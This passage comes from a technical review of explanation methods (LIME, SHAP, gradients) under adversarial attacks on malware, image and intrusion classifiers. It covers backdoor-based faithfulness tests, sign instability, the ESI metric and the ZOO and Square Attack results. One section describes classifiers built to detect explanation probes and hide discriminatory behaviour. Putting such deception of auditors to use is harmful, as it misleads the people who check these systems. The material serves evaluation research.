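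They propose tests that use inputs the network has learned to handle. One of them relies on a backdoor, a pattern that a network learns during training to associate with a particular label:

1. Continue training a finished network on examples that contain the pattern, and save copies of the network along the way.
2. Show each copy an input with the pattern, and record the probability of the associated label. This probability rises as the network learns the backdoor.
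3. Explain each copy's prediction, and calculate what share of the pattern is among the highest-ranked features.
4. Calculate the correlation between the probability and this share.

For one image network, the correlation was 0.979 for plain gradients and 0.607 for LIME, which suggests that gradients tracked the network's growing reliance on the pattern more closely than LIME did. A related test keeps the network fixed and varies the input.

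Under the removal-type tests, every method seemed to fail on complex data, but the trend tests indicated that some methods, including integrated gradients, worked well. The complexity of the data affected faithfulness more than that of the model, and the explanation method's settings also had a large effect. He, Chen and colleagues warn that some researchers choose settings that make explanations look sensible to people, without checking whether the explanations are faithful.

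The backdoor test has the advantage of a known cause, but a correlation doesn't show how much of that cause the explanation found. If the probability rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 while the share of the pattern the explanation finds rises from 10% to 15% to 20%, the correlation is perfect, although the final explanation misses 80% of the pattern. The test also checks only where the important features are, not whether their signs are right, so it is better evidence about overlap measures than about PSPP.

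### Repeated runs and empty explanations

In Warnecke and colleagues' comparison, the overlap between the top 10 features from different LIME runs was 0.45 to 0.48 on three of the networks. On the fourth, which reads the raw instructions of an Android program, it was 0.04 for LIME and 0.007 for SHAP. The random variants chosen for a run can therefore strongly affect the result. These figures don't measure how many signs were wrong, because a feature can drop out of the top 10 without changing sign.

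The number of variants may be part of the problem. Warnecke and colleagues used 500 for LIME, and explaining a CuckooTrace file would then require estimating 1,549 coefficients from 500 outputs. Many linear models fit such data equally well, so which one LIME returns depends on the sample and on the fitting method's bias toward small coefficients.

Amich and Eshete checked stability by running SHAP 100 times on one digit image and found a variation of about 1%. This is reassuring for that image, but they used LIME to explain seven of their eight classifiers, all on malware, where instability is a greater concern. LIME creates random variants of the input, while SHAP's Deep Explainer compares the image with a set of reference images, so its results vary mainly when that set changes. A stable explanation could also repeat the same error in every run.

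Some explanations fail completely. LIME and Kernel SHAP create variants of an input by turning features off, then measure how the prediction changes. If only the predicted labels are available and almost every variant gets the same one, there is too little change to measure. Warnecke and colleagues found that some explanations worked when as few as 5% of the variants had the opposite label. For one Android malware detector, only 31% of harmless apps reached that level. In one case, SHAP returned zeros for every feature.

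A malicious file that evades detection also has the label "harmless", so its explanation may consist entirely of zeros. All the attacker's changes are then neutral, and the file's PSPP and PSPE are both zero. The file can't count towards the HCR, and it lowers the APE. The risk is smaller for an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, because the file is then close to the threshold and many variants may fall on the other side. Fitting the explanation to probabilities instead of labels would also reduce the risk.

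### Signs near zero

Even a very stable explanation can produce unstable counts. The following hypothetical attack on a malware detector makes five changes. The attributions are for the true label, "malware", and come from two runs of the same method on the same file.

| Change | Attribution in run 1 | Attribution in run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1200 | −0.1194 |
| B | −0.0600 | −0.0605 |
| C | +0.0900 | +0.0895 |
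| D | −0.0004 | +0.0005 |
| E | −0.0006 | +0.0003 |
| **PSPP** | **0.8** | **0.4** |
| **PSPE** | **0.2** | **0.6** |

No attribution changed by more than 0.0009 between the two runs, which is less than 1% of the largest one. But D and E switched from correctly directed to misdirected, so the PSPE tripled and the PSPP fell below the threshold of 0.5. If the file evaded the detector, it would count towards the HCR in run 1 but not in run 2. A variation of about 1% in the attributions can therefore change the scores substantially.

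If the errors are normally distributed with standard deviation s, a feature whose true attribution is s gets the wrong sign in about 16% of runs, and one whose true attribution is 2s does so in about 2%. A minimum-size cut-off, like the neutral band suggested earlier, prevents most of these sign errors. With a cut-off of 0.001, both runs give a PSPP of 0.4 and a PSPE of 0.2. An analyst could set the cut-off at two or three times the standard deviation between runs, which is less arbitrary than choosing a round number.

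The alternative is to average many runs and accept a sign only if the mean is at least two standard errors from zero. If the attributions have mean m and standard deviation s across runs, this takes about (2s/m)² runs. For s = 0.0008 and m = 0.0002, that is 64 runs. Averaging can determine the sign of a small attribution, but it takes a lot of computation, and a feature with such a small effect may not deserve the same weight as change A. Repeated runs also can't correct a method that consistently gets a sign wrong.

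The APE can hide the problem. Suppose 40% of an attack's changes have no real effect and get a random sign. On average, half of them count as misdirected, which adds 20 percentage points to the APE. Over thousands of files the random errors average out, so a second calculation would give nearly the same APE even though the signs of those individual changes are meaningless. An analyst can detect this by reporting how many changes keep their sign between runs.

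### Small alterations to the image

*SAFARI* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) tested how explanations respond when an image changes slightly, which rerunning an explanation on the same input can't show. It looked for two kinds of failure. In one, the classifier keeps its label but the explanation changes substantially, with a correlation below 0.4 between the old and new attributions. In the other, the label becomes wrong but the explanation stays much the same, with a correlation above 0.6.

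For each kind, they searched for the worst case with a genetic algorithm, which starts with many altered images and repeatedly combines and mutates the ones closest to a failure. They also estimated how often random alterations of limited size cause a failure. Because some failures are extremely rare, they broke the probability into a chain of more common steps. For example, five successive steps with a probability of 0.1 each give a probability of 1 in 100,000.

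On handwritten digits, 63% to 73% of random alterations changed the explanation but not the label, for both LIME and SHAP. On CIFAR-10 photographs, only 1% to 3% did. Huang and colleagues conclude that using more variants per explanation makes little difference, which is true of the worst cases. On celebrity photographs, however, raising LIME's variants from 50 to 500 cut the share of random alterations that changed the explanation from 31% to 0.4%.

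Much of the fragility came from the patches of pixels that LIME and SHAP switch on and off. The tests used about 40 patches per image, and a small alteration can move their boundaries. The next table shows the results when Huang and colleagues kept the original patches and used LIME with 200 variants.

| Images | Random alterations that change only the explanation, new patches | The same, original patches | Highest correlation found after a wrong label, new patches | The same, original patches |
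|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 69% | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% | below the search's limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Celebrity faces | 1.7% | below the search's limit | 0.98 | 0.83 |

Huang and colleagues attribute the lack of robustness to the shape of the classifier's loss rather than to the explanation methods. For random alterations, however, their results suggest that the patches are the cause. The 69% figure doesn't apply to the 2021 experiments, because malware tables don't have patches and Deep Explainer gives each pixel its own attribution.

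Fixing the patches did much less to prevent the second failure. A search could still find misclassified images whose explanations closely resembled those of the original images. Such cases are rare among random alterations, at less than one in 100,000 for digits, but an attacker doesn't choose at random. An explanation that barely changes after a successful attack can't show which alterations caused the misclassification. An attacker who knew that a defender would calculate PSPP could try to distort the score in this way.

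Adversarial training made both predictions and explanations more robust. It lowered the highest correlation found after a wrong label from 0.93 to 0.59 for digits, but only from 0.85 to 0.80 for CIFAR-10. A difference in APE between an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one could therefore be partly due to the quality of their explanations.

### Classifiers built to mislead

The owner of a classifier can also mislead an explanation method without changing the input. LIME and SHAP both test the classifier on artificial variants of an input, which often look different from real data. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that an owner can build a classifier that detects these variants and treats them differently from real inputs. The explanation then describes behavior that real inputs never trigger.

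They demonstrated this with criminal justice and credit data. Their classifiers made discriminatory decisions about real cases, but LIME and SHAP gave explanations that appeared unbiased. LIME was more vulnerable than SHAP. The seller of a malware detector could similarly make the attributions for an attacked file, and the PSPP calculated from them, look better or worse than they should.

Someone who trains and tests their own detector has no reason to do this, so it probably doesn't explain the 2021 results. But the weakness that makes the deception possible also affects classifiers that weren't built to deceive. LIME and SHAP calculate attributions from the classifier's output on each variant, and that output may be close to arbitrary when a variant combines features that never occur together in real programs.

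Warnecke and colleagues judged from earlier research that none of their six explanation methods was robust to manipulation. They noted that many attacks on explanations require access to the model and were designed for images. A yes/no feature in malware data can't change by an imperceptible amount, so these attacks would need adapting.

### Attribution drift on phishing and intrusion data

Two 2026 studies measured how attributions change under attack on tabular security data. The earlier one, by Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers*, used neural networks that detect phishing websites and network intrusions. For each feature i, it calculates the drift, averaged over 256 test inputs:

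driftᵢ = average of |φᵢ(x′) − φᵢ(x)|

Here φᵢ is the feature's SHAP value before or after the attack. Features with the largest gradients also tended to drift the most. Rajhans and Khawarey see this as evidence that robustness and interpretability fail together, but a perfectly explained linear model would show the same pattern. If an attack moves every feature by ε, the attribution of a feature with weight w changes by |w|ε. Drift can therefore be a correct response to a changed input and doesn't by itself show that the explanation has become less reliable.

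Drift also doesn't show whether an attribution has changed sign. An attribution that falls from +0.40 to +0.10 has a drift of 0.30 and still supports the same label. One that moves from +0.01 to −0.01 has a drift of only 0.02, but its sign has changed.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, extended the work to random forests and XGBoost, a method similar to LightGBM. They used four datasets and calculated the attributions with TreeSHAP. They also introduced the Explainability Stability Index (ESI). If D(ε) is the average drift over all features when the attack may change each feature by up to ε, then

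ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫ D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε

with the integral running from 0 to the largest limit tested, ε_max. Suppose the drift is 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 at limits of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Dividing by the last value gives 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The average height of the curve, starting from zero, is 0.58, so the ESI is 0.42. Drift that grows in a straight line always gives 0.5.

The ESI depends only on the shape of the curve, so it would still be 0.42 if every drift value in the example were ten times as large. Rajhans and Khawarey therefore describe it as a relative measure, better suited to tracking one model than to comparing models.

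The main ESI results use ZOO, an attack that estimates the gradient by slightly changing one feature at a time and measuring the effect on the loss. Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss. The table also shows a robustness index, the average accuracy over all the limits tested.

| Dataset | XGBoost robustness, ZOO | XGBoost robustness, Square Attack | XGBoost ESI | Random forest ESI |
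|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 | 0.287 |
| UNSW-NB15 (intrusions) | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 | 0.142 |
| NF-ToN-IoT (connected devices) | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 | 0.214 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 | 0.140 |

ZOO barely works on tree ensembles such as XGBoost, which makes them look almost invulnerable. A tree ensemble gives the same output throughout a region of inputs and jumps to a different output at the region's edge. ZOO estimates the gradient by making small changes to the input. These usually stay inside one region, so the estimated gradient is zero and the attack moves in an essentially random direction. Increasing the number of steps from 20 to 200 made no difference on the phishing data. Square Attack, which doesn't need a gradient, easily fooled the same models.

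Rajhans and Khawarey conclude that an attack too weak to fool a classifier can still mislead the people who read its explanations. The attributions did change, but TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values exactly, so the new values may accurately describe the altered inputs. An analyst could be misled if the most prominent features changed while the label stayed the same, but the ESI doesn't measure whether that happened.

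The differences between the models are also uncertain. The random forest had a higher ESI than XGBoost in all five repetitions on UNSW-NB15, in four of five on the phishing and HIKARI-2021 data, and in three of five on NF-ToN-IoT. With Square Attack, the order reversed on HIKARI-2021, where the random forest scored 0.093 and XGBoost 0.176. XGBoost's lowest score was 0.056. With ten evenly spaced limits, including zero, the formula gives this score if the drift reaches its full size at the smallest nonzero limit and then stays level, whether that drift is large or small.

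Raw drift is also hard to compare across models. On HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack, XGBoost's drift was about ten times the random forest's, but the TreeSHAP values were in log-odds for XGBoost and in probability for the random forest. This difference in units could account for much of the gap.

ZOO's failure on XGBoost is another reason not to treat a high APE as a sign of robustness. On the phishing data, ZOO's almost random changes could produce a high APE even though a better attack lowers the model's average accuracy to 36%.
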